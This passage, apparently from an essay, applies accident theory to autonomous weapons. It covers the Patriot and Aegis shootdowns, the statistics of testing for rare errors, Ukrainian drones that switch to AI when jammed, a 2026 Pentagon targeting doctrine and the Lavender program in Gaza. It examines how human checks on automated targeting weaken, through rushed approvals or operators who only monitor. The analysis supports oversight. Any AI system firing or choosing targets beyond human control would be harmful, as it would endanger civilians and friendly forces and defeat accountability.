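Several writers have applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that such weapons are complex and tightly coupled, and may do great damage before anyone can intervene. Copies of a weapon also share the same flaws. If 100 soldiers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging a situation, it is practically impossible for all of them to misjudge it. 100 copies of one program can have the same average error rate because of a shared flaw that appears in 1 situation in 1,000, and in that situation all 100 fail together.

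The political scientist Stephanie Carvin reached a similar conclusion in *Normal Autonomous Accidents* (2017), arguing that failures result from the weapons' complexity and that better design can't eliminate them. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, drew on the nuclear record in *How viable is international arms control for military AI?* (2019) and doubted that a promise of meaningful human control would be enough to prevent such accidents. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that a person who must act fast on what machines report has less control than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The Tornado case supports both Maas and Danzig, since people were in the loop and approved the shot.

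John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army, and his account in *Patriot Wars* (2017) fits the theory less well. Operational tests had already revealed that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor prepared crews for it. He also thought the Army misunderstood the operators' job. People are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, so an automated weapon needs crews with more expertise, but the Army had trained them with rote drills.

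If Hawley is right, the accidents were avoidable, because the Army's own tests had already found the fault. High reliability theorists would prescribe much the same remedy as Hawley did. Sagan's point about organizational interests could still explain why the Army did not act on the test results.

Automation can also be more reliable than frightened people. When the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the cruiser's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while sailors reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators thought stress had distorted how the crew read the data. A computer does not get tired or expect an attack because of recent news. This is a strong argument for automation that gives people better information, but a weaker one for letting systems fire automatically, because in 2003 the errors came from the Patriot's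 computers.

Defenders of these weapons can also point out that armies are able to test wartime modes in advance. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" and in realistic conditions, and a simulator can run the automatic mode thousands of times without endangering anyone. But rare errors need a great many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system would mistake fewer than 1 sortie in 41,000 for a missile, testers would need a run without a single error of about

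$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/41{,}000)}\approx 123{,}000$$

encounters. A simulator could manage that number. The results would be worth only as much as the simulation, and testers in 2002 would have had to think of a battery without its communications equipment and launchers on standby in automatic mode.

Scharre contrasts the Patriot units with the Navy's Aegis crews of recent years, who tailor the rules for automatic fire to each mission and rehearse them. This practice has not prevented every mistake. On 22 December 2024, after weeks of missile and drone attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 for an enemy missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

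### AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026

Public evidence from recent wars mostly covers what AI does, and seldom the checks that came before it. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in trucks. The service said that operators flew the drones by hand, but that some drones switched to AI and continued along a planned route when they lost their signal. An enemy's jamming can therefore weaken a check directly, by removing the human operator in the middle of an attack. In the Patriot cases, the adversary's response did not directly weaken a check. The service did not explain how it had tested the AI mode, and reported no mishap with it.

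The main public evidence on the 2026 US war with Iran is a change of doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing them. In these principles, the Pentagon says that a human currently starts each action, and it foresees systems in which AI starts the action and a human monitors. It says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and admits that this raises serious moral and legal problems. People who only monitor would be in the position that Hawley found so difficult for Patriot crews.

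The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Its Joint Staff said the new text came from several years' work, including lessons from exercises and wargames, so the war may not have prompted it. The doctrine also adds material on avoiding harm to civilians.

The doctrine appeared a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg does not report that AI played a role, so it would be wrong to count the strike as an AI accident on this evidence.

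The most specific claim that an army shortened a check on AI comes from an earlier war, in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants there. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although the army knew about 10 percent of the program's identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

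If the officers were right, a person approved every strike, but that approval barely worked as a check. An auditor who asked only whether a human was in the loop would have missed the problem. The auditor would have learned more from the time spent on each decision and the share of the program's suggestions that officers rejected. None of the public statements on the Iran war includes either figure.
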